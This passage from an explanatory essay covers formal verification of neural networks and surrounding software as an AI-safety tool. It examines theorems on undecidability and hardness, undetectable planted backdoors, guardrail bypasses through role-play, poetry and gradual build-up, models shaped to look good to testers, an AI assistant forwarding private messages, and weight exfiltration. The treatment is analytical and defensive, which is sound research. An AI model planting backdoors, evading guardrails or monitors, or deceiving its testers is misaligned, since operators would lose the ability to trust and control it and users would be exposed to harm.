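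This answer would also require an operator to trust the program that watches the training. Anyone can check a proof, even one from an untrusted source, but ARC argues that its explanations need not be checkable in this way. If training tried many sets of weights and kept an unusually unlucky one, the explanation may only be able to state this, and the estimator has to accept it without verification. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator could verify, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

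ARC's researchers describe further obstacles. The personal account says they don't fully understand a single non-trivial case of a network with learned structure, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". Real data are another problem, because no one can deduce from first principles how often users ask for help with homework. ARC would estimate such facts from samples. It would still not sample the model itself, because training may have shaped the model, but not the users' questions, to look good to its testers. ARC also has little to offer yet on how to specify the behaviour a model should have.

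In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance that this will be clear within six to twelve months.

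## Theorems about what cannot be proved or detected

ARC's second bet fails if a good explanation of a network exists but takes far too long to find. Nobody has proved that this happens for the networks people use, but theorems do rule out fast methods, or any method at all, for broad classes of programs and networks. These theorems apply to a real system only if it meets their assumptions.

### Questions no program can answer

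Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program P and input w, whether P stops when run on w. Suppose a checking program could decide whether any given program ever prints the word LAUNCH. For any P and w, we can write a program Q that runs P on w with printing switched off, then prints LAUNCH. Q prints LAUNCH exactly when P stops on w, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

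This rules out a single method that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the Lean version of zlib. It also doesn't apply to one fixed network with a bounded set of inputs. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a program can run all 16.8 million lists and report the answer. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^4814 full-length inputs. Checking them all is impractical, but a program that did so would eventually stop with the right answer, so the question is decidable. It is also decidable for a ReLU network whose inputs are real numbers, because n neurons have at most 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a solver can check each combination separately.

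Rice's theorem applies to agents that can run any program, store unlimited data and continue forever. Someone could ask such an agent to run a program P on an input w and do something forbidden if P ever stops, so predicting whether the agent will do it requires deciding whether P stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to conclude that every non-trivial alignment property of such AI systems is undecidable when the domain is infinite. Under those assumptions the conclusion is correct. However, a developer doesn't need a method that works for every possible agent, and can build an agent that is easy to prove things about. Real agents also have limited memory, and an operator can shut them down after a fixed number of steps. If the set of possible inputs is also finite, the question becomes decidable, though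 running every case would usually take far too long.

A property can sometimes be enforced even when no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. For example, a monitor can shut down any program just before it completes the word LAUNCH. The combined system never prints the word, and proving this only requires examining the monitor. This works because the word is easy to recognise, but nobody knows how to write a monitor that recognises every text that would help someone carry out an attack.

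The same 2026 paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a system of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then it cannot prove some true statements. The paper infers that some safe agents cannot be proved safe within the chosen system. But a developer who insists on a proof can reject those agents along with the unsafe ones. This excludes some good designs, and the theorem does not show how many.

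### How long a verifier may have to search

For one network and a bounded set of inputs, the obstacle is time. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists.

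Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 0 if all three parts are 0, and exactly 1 if any of them is 1. The last layer adds the results for all n clauses. The sum can reach n only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true, so a verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches n can solve 3-SAT.

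But a network's inputs are real numbers, so the translation has to force them to be 0 or 1. The original proof adds a small test for each input to do this, but 0.5 also passes the test. Setting every variable to 0.5 then satisfies every clause, because the three parts add up to 1.5. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired problems with this step and with another part of the proof. The two-unit network f is enough to fix this step. Shifted by a half, it becomes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance is ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

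Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is in NP by treating the list of active and inactive neurons as the proposed solution. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method for linear inequalities quickly finds a suitable input if there is one. Verification is therefore fast when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Without ReLUs, it is ordinary linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons rather than the total number.

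Other restrictions don't make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output and, separately, for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that even proving that a single output never exceeds a limit, the kind of claim that was easy for f, is hard for networks with one hidden layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the variables of a 3-SAT problem in the base-4 digits of one input number, using 1 for true and 3 for false. A network can therefore be hard to verify even if it has only one input, at least when the allowed inputs are numbers of this form.

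A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness properties are co-NP-complete, which is the counterpart of NP-complete for claims that something does not exist. Most researchers believe that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, then in any proof system where a program can check proofs quickly, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness, and understanding those networks would not help. This gives some support to the suspicion of Gross and colleagues that structureless errors often cancel without any short explanation, but the hard networks in these theorems were constructed to encode logic problems rather than trained to do something useful.

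### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so most networks could still be easy to verify. The best verifier in the 2026 competition settled 94 percent of the claims.

Verifiers may succeed in practice because small random changes make hard cases easy. The simplex method for linear inequalities is slow on some specially built problems, but a little random noise in the numbers makes it fast, which is the usual explanation for its speed in practice. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that this explanation fails for ReLU networks. The success of verifiers probably depends more on the claims people give them. Small input regions and certified training both leave few neurons unstable. No theorem shows whether large networks trained in the ordinary way will be this easy to verify.

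NP-completeness also leaves open how slow the best method must be. For more precise limits, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some positive number c, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time. Apart from a smaller factor, it is

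2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so no positive c can work. The method applies to clauses of any fixed length, and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies ETH, is false too.

Some limits on verification depended on ETH. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. A known method takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps for a network with ℓ layers and d inputs whose description takes N bits. The paper proved that if ETH is true, no method can do much better, because the exponent has to grow roughly like (ℓ + d)² for some networks. The proof is still valid, but ETH is false, so the proof no longer gives any reason to think that a much faster method is impossible. Such a method may still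 not exist, since, as Fortnow points out, the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is not.

The NP-completeness of verification doesn't depend on ETH, and P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm also changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical 3-SAT programs.

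The new 3-SAT method doesn't speed up the rest of NP either. To use it on another problem, we have to translate that problem into 3-SAT, and for problems such as the travelling salesman, the translation adds too many variables for the method to save any time. Network verification probably has the same difficulty, because a formula needs many true-or-false variables to represent each weighted sum.

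### How hard it is to find a circuit

If an explanation shortens a proof, the time spent finding the explanation counts too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard it is to answer many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They distinguish local questions, about one or a few known inputs, from global ones, about every possible input.

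| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself? | Hard | Harder |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every working circuit? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | Hard, but feasible if the set is small | Hard |
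| Which circuit works, and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | Fast | Unknown |

"Hard" here means NP-hard or co-NP-hard. The first question becomes harder when it covers all inputs because the search for a circuit then contains a second search, over inputs. A proposed circuit can be checked on a known input by running it. Checking it for all inputs requires showing that no input makes it disagree with the network, which is itself a hard verification problem.

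Approximating the smallest working circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a working circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage of its size we choose. The problem is also hard for methods that are allowed to use random numbers or to fail occasionally. Adolfi and colleagues found that it stays hard even when the network has few layers.

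The fifth question in the table is easy because we can answer it by removing neurons one at a time. The whole network gives the right output, and a network with every neuron removed normally does not, so the output must first change at some step. The circuit just before that step works, and it needs the neuron removed in that step. Its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

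They think this explains much of what researchers see in experiments. The usual automatic search removes components one at a time. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. We should then expect circuits that contain unnecessary parts and that match the network on the tested inputs but not on others, which is what researchers often find.

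These are again worst-case results. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although they think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that methods have found poor or inconsistent circuits, which may be because the problem is hard for real networks or because the methods are bad. The theorems cover multilayer perceptrons, and since transformers contain these, they also apply to searches for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons.

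The hardness of finding the smallest circuit matters less for proofs than it seems. A proof needs an explanation that leads to a good bound, and a circuit with a few extra neurons may provide one nearly as well as the smallest circuit. The results in the global column are a more serious obstacle, because a security proof has to cover every allowed input.

### Tampering that inspection cannot find

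The hard networks discussed so far are accidents or mathematical constructions, but an adversary might supply one on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier of a trained model can plant some kinds of hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of the model will find.

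Secure communication relies on the same kind of assumptions. The refutation of ETH doesn't threaten them, because the new algorithm still takes far longer than any fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem covers only some planted behaviour, and many real backdoors may be crude enough to find, as the trigger word in the small story model was. But an operator who downloads weights from a stranger and finds nothing suspicious has no guarantee that they are free of backdoors, however good the tools.

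This limits proofs as well as tests. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could examine the weights of any clean model of the affected kind and prove that it contains no such behaviour. The verifier could never prove this about a tampered model, so its success or failure would reveal whether a model had been tampered with, which the theorem rules out. Any fast, sound verifier must therefore usually fail on clean models of that kind too, and a failure would not tell an operator whether the model had been tampered with.

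The argument assumes that the inspector has only the finished model. A developer, by contrast, can choose an architecture and a training method that make a proof easy to find, as certified training does, and then publish the proof with the weights. Anyone can then check that the proof holds for exactly those weights, without trusting the developer or searching for a proof. A tampered model that violates the property can't have a valid proof that it satisfies it. ARC's plan to record structure during training also depends on access to the model while it is being built.

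For weights of unknown origin, it is therefore reasonable to ask the supplier for a proof and to treat its absence as a risk. At present, requiring such a proof would exclude every large language model. The proven property must also be broad enough, since a certificate that a network is robust around a thousand test pictures does not protect against behaviour that appears only on other pictures.

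### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system. NIST therefore recommends that operators keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to recover from successful attacks. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, appeared in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

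An earlier version, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, sets out the theorem in full. A policy Π blocks certain prompts. A checker C receives a statement T about those prompts and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that for every checker C there is a true statement T with

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The implications for security depend on T. In Vassilev's proof, T is the statement that no program of n bits or fewer outputs x, where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, and the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so T is true for some x.

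Now consider a program that searches all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. Suppose the part of the program that doesn't depend on n takes 10,000 bits, and n is 20,000. Writing down n takes 15 more bits, so the program is 10,015 bits long. If the checker accepted a proof, this program would output x, contradicting the proof that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can do so. The checker therefore never accepts one. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it works if a program can list the blocked prompts.

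But T is about how far x can be compressed, not whether x is harmful or whether the guardrails catch it. In fact, the proof takes x from the prompts that the policy does block. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. A policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because it meets all the theorem's conditions and no prompt evades it. Such a policy is useless, but the theorem doesn't address usefulness, so it can't settle the more important question of whether guardrails can stop all harmful requests and still let useful ones through.

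Vassilev's version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a further problem. The search program has to contain the guardrails in order to list what they block. If they include a classifier with a billion 16-bit weights, the program is at least 16 billion bits long, and the argument needs an n larger than that. But a prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, is only about 32 million bits long, and a program can print it by containing it. For such an n, T is false for every prompt, so there is no unprovable truth. Vassilev's proof counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept T, but the theorem as stated also requires T to be true.

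The practical advice to keep updating guardrails is still good, for other reasons. Vassilev describes many ways to disguise a harmful request, such as role-play, poetry or a gradual build-up over a conversation, and cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. This is evidence that current guardrails can be bypassed. Even a proof that every finite set of guardrails can be bypassed would not be a reason to update them, because the updated set would also be finite. The case for updating is economic. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, and whether updates achieve this has to be measured.

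An operator can still prove limits on what a successful prompt can do. If the software around a model gives it no way to transfer money, no prompt can make it transfer any, and the proof is about ordinary code rather than the model's weights.

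## Proofs tested against running software and hardware

A proven limit on what a prompt can do holds in practice only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. Arithmetic is one place where they can differ. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but a chip stores each one in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or fewer for a neural network, and rounds the result of almost every step.

### When rounding breaks a guarantee

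The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and the order of a sum matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neuron in a large network adds up thousands of products in an order set by the chip's software. That order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the server is handling at once, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

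Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then hold for the exact value of the network's output, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call theoretical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. An operator needs practical soundness, which means the bounds hold for the number the deployed machine returns. In the example above, a verifier that uses the second order has nothing to round and proves that the result is exactly 1, but a chip that uses the first order returns 0.

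Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic and its variants don't guarantee practical soundness, and argue that guaranteeing it takes much more computation. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine running them, and used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested.

Others had found similar problems earlier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found pictures that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified the region around them. Floating-point error can also invalidate the guarantees of randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, show an example where the usual method certifies a distance of 1.26 although an input 0.8 away changes the answer, and they give a corrected method that is about as fast.

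One defence is to prove a slightly stronger claim, which leaves a margin for rounding. If a neuron adds n products whose sizes total S, the error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about nS/2²⁴, whatever order they are added in. For 1,000 products of size 1 or less, this limit is about 0.06. If the chip also keeps the running total in 16 bits, the limit rises to about 490, which is too large to be useful. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but as with structureless error, a proof can't assume that rounding errors cancel.

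### Certificates that a second program can check

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. These are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult claim, so a false "proved" looks like a success. Zhou and colleagues (2024) built SoundnessBench, a set of networks with counterexamples hidden where the usual attack programs don't find them. Any verifier that reports a proof of a claim these counterexamples disprove must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in well-known verifiers.

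The usual remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The idea works for the small network g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x) and the claim that g(x) is at most 1.02 for x between −1 and 1. The certificate has two parts:

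- For x ≥ 0, g(x) = 1.02x. Multiply the condition x ≤ 1 by 1.02 to get g(x) ≤ 1.02.
- For x < 0, g(x) = −0.97x. Multiply the condition −x ≤ 1 by 0.97 to get g(x) ≤ 0.97.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and do the multiplications with exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the split or the numbers 1.02 and 0.97. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so the method works for every case in which the network is linear. A certificate for a large network may need separate multipliers for each of a great many cases.

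Isac and colleagues tested their method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it produced certificates for almost all of the proofs and took little extra time. Their checker was an ordinary C++ program, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant, and proved it correct. This removes Marabou from the trusted base. The rounding problem remains, because the certificate still describes the network in exact arithmetic rather than as the chip runs it.

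### Machine-learning software with proofs

Another approach is to write the machine-learning software inside a proof assistant from the start. Selsam, Liang and Dill did this in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Their system, Certigrad, computes the gradients used in training. Mistakes in such code are easy to miss because a network trained with slightly wrong gradients often still learns, but less well.

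Certigrad handles models that involve random choices, so it estimates each gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues proved in Lean that these estimates equal the true gradient on average. They then used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and regenerate its data, about as well as Google's TensorFlow could. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the system relies on an unverified library for fast matrix operations. The theorem covers only the training code, so it doesn't constrain what the trained network does.

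TorchLean, by George and colleagues, covers the finished network. Instead of exporting a copy for the verifier, it has one definition of the network in Lean, which it uses both to run the network and to prove things about it. It has three main parts:

1. An engineer builds the network with commands like those of PyTorch, the most common machine-learning library. TorchLean translates them into a graph of basic operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning.
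2. A model of 32-bit arithmetic, which Lean can run, specifies how each operation rounds. Separate theorems relate the rounded results to exact ones.
3. A checker accepts certificates based on interval bounds and linear relaxation, so a fast outside program can search for the bounds without anyone having to trust it.

George and colleagues used TorchLean to check the robustness of small classifiers, the errors of small networks that solve physics equations, and the stability of small neural controllers. An operator who wants speed will run the network on a GPU with the manufacturer's routines, and then has to assume or test that those routines agree with TorchLean's definitions, including the order in which numbers are added.

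### Proofs of ordinary software at a new scale

The code around a neural network is ordinary software, which people have known how to verify for decades. They rarely did because it took so long. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 435 lines of C per person-year, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

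AI suits this work because nobody has to trust the proof's author, as Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025). The bogus proof that exploited a bug in Lean shows that Kleppmann was too optimistic in calling it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. However, repairing one checker protects every proof that relies on it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work, and its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs of neural networks. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which already tests them by running small programs that pass odd inputs to the library and watching for crashes. The team converted these tests into specifications,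 which require that the program not crash on any input below a size limit, rather than only on the inputs tried so far. Claude then had to prove this about the compiled program.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered inputs of up to 64 MB, which allows more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs. A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so failed attempts also revealed bugs, and Claude had to patch some libraries before the proofs could succeed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

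Sources disagree on the length of the proofs. OpenNET and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) report about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports a billion. The smaller figure fits the other numbers better, since OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines per compiled program, or roughly 143 million lines for the 239 test programs.

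Comparing these totals directly with seL4's would be misleading, because the seL4 team proved that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic's no-crash specification would be met even by a program that stopped immediately without reading its input. According to OpenNET, Claude did prove a stronger property in at least one case, showing that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format.

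This project and two others from the same autumn work on machine code, the instructions the processor runs. Proofs about machine code are longer than proofs about source code, but they don't require trusting the compiler, and they apply to programs written in any language.

Anthropic chose RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set, and acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 worked on verifying x86 programs. Zellic's first result covers a program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) uses string comparison to show how much harder x86 code is to verify. The simple RISC-V version takes 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The standard x86 library selects a version with 316 instructions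 and 45 jumps, which every program runs before its own code begins.

The third project has the most ambitious theorems. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's agents verified libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. The work had four parts:

1. An agent, guided by people, wrote Lean specifications of what the code must guarantee.
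2. A model in Lean defined what each ARM instruction does.
3. Other agents searched for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

The fourth part stops agents from adding hypotheses to make a theorem easier.

The theorems cover forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker has broken into a device. The symbolic proofs assume that encryption can't be broken without the key. The computational proofs are more realistic and put an upper limit on the chance that an attacker with limited computing power succeeds.

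The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, so people have to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof. Human experts reviewed every specification, and agents flagged about 1 percent of the code for further review, according to the DeepMind announcement that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. The project took four weeks.

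*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the researchers also tested their specifications by putting two real, long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the agents proved the altered code insecure. A specification so weak that any program satisfied it would have failed this test. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and people already knew how to describe both.

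| System | What the theorems guarantee | What they assume or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code does only what its specification allows | The first proof assumed a correct compiler, correct hardware and some correct assembly code |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Single-threaded programs, and models of RISC-V and Linux |
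| Zellic's x86 program | Every run that reaches the main program ends in a specified way | One processor type, no outside interference, and Linux grants all requests for memory. The program may still crash during start-up |
| Signal | Ten security theorems about one-to-one messages | Sound basic cryptography. They leave out group chats, phone apps, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use |

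EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the Signal proofs cover a test program containing the one-to-one messaging code, not all of libsignal. The proofs also took a great deal of computing power. Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before the method can handle all the world's software.

All these proofs assume that the processor and memory follow their specifications. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this assumption can fail on a graphics chip that several users share. The attack flipped bits in another user's data, and a single flipped bit cut an image network's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Error-correcting memory, which many data-centre chips have, makes the attack much harder.

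### Verified systems with bugs

Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". People prove particular properties of a system, and systems known as verified, including CompCert and seL4, have had bugs.

Keles argues mainly that a bug report is easier for a person to check than a proof. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the program on the reported input. A proof covers every input, so a mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker can undermine all of it, and people find these parts hard to review. A proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it still relies on the models of the processor and of Linux.

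Years of peer review and use by other researchers helped find such mistakes in seL4 and CompCert. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review in this way. Some software, such as a user interface, may not even have a precise notion of correctness to prove.

Leip had already given part of the answer. The checker and the processor model are the same for every program, so people can review them once and reuse them, and the statement for each new program is much shorter than its proof. This argument is convincing for the no-crash property, where one short specification covers hundreds of programs, but less convincing for Signal, where most of the difficulty is in deciding what "secure" should mean.

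Studies of older verified systems also support a more favourable view of proofs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports more than 325 compiler bugs found by testing with randomly generated programs. In CompCert, the tests found some bugs in unverified parts, but after about six years of processor time they had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. These came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none was in the verified protocols. In both studies, the proofs worked as intended, and reviewers knew where to look for the remaining bugs.

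Proving that a program is correct requires a proof about its actual code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise a software library in Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that in a run like this the AI also writes the model of the code and chooses what to prove, so a successful proof may describe a model that differs from the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless, because a theorem about a model applies to the program only if the two match.

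### What this protects in an AI system

The software around a language model includes the inference server, which receives users' requests, runs the model and returns its answers. Much of this software is the kind of code Claude verified, such as programs that read documents, pictures and compressed files. A memory flaw in one of these programs could let an attacker steal or replace the model's weights, and a no-crash theorem rules out many such flaws.

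The proofs don't yet cover the part of the server that computes the network's output. They apply to programs on ordinary processors, but large models run on graphics chips, which do many thousands of calculations at once. Special compilers translate the network into instructions for those chips and may reorder sums to save time. Proving that the chip computes the function in the weights file would require a model of the chip's instructions, a proof about the compiled routines, and bounds on the rounding error for any order the compiler might choose.

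A theorem can protect a model's weights without describing the neural network. In *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits*, Greenblatt (2024) proposes restricting how much data can leave a data centre. A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits takes up about a terabyte. If the only connection to the outside passes through a device that sends at most one megabyte per second, copying the model out would take over 11 days, while users could still receive about 250,000 tokens of text per second. The program on that device could be short enough to verify completely, and the theorem about it would hold even if an attacker, or the model, controlled every other machine in the data centre. Rounding the weights to four bits would cut the time to about three days, so the operator would still need to notice the theft in time.

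Thieves can steal a model without exploiting a software flaw. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, including breaking into the building, tampering with equipment before delivery, and bribing or threatening employees. Verified code helps with some of these, for example by requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights, but that doesn't prevent theft if both have been bribed.

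None of these theorems limits what the model does with the access it has. A verified server returns exactly what the weights compute, including instructions for an attack. If an agent has permission to delete files, a verified operating system will delete them when the agent requests it. Even if Signal's encryption is flawless, an AI assistant on one person's phone can read the decrypted messages and forward them to a stranger. The Signal theorems don't rule this out because they only cover attackers outside the conversation.

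## Proposals for guaranteed safety and what experts expect of them

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want guarantees that cover the AI system itself and every dangerous machine it might control, as well as ordinary software. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or surpass people at nearly every task.

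### Why only proof would be enough

Their argument assumes that an AGI may be malicious or controlled by malicious people, and that it will be at least as good as the best human hackers at finding weaknesses. Training a model to behave well makes failures rarer, but such an adversary looks for the ones that remain. It can also fake the evidence that people use to judge whether a system is safe. But it can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the checker can be very small. For example, one for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python. People can therefore let an untrusted AI search for proofs, as long as the checker has no bugs.

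Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than formal proof is enough, citing Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property of the computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way.

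This is correct in principle if the axioms describe the machine completely, because a list of every possible run would itself be a proof. But the theorem doesn't limit a proof's length, so a system can be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that an operator without a proof can't be certain that no flaw exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. Powerful chips would run only programs whose proofs pass this check. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. Further rules would govern how people could change these rules, for example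 by a vote.

The plan has several layers of defence. Terrorists who wanted to release an engineered virus might need software to design it, chips to run the software, a machine to make the DNA and drones to spread it. Each of these would require a proof of safety. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get this protection first, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make them.

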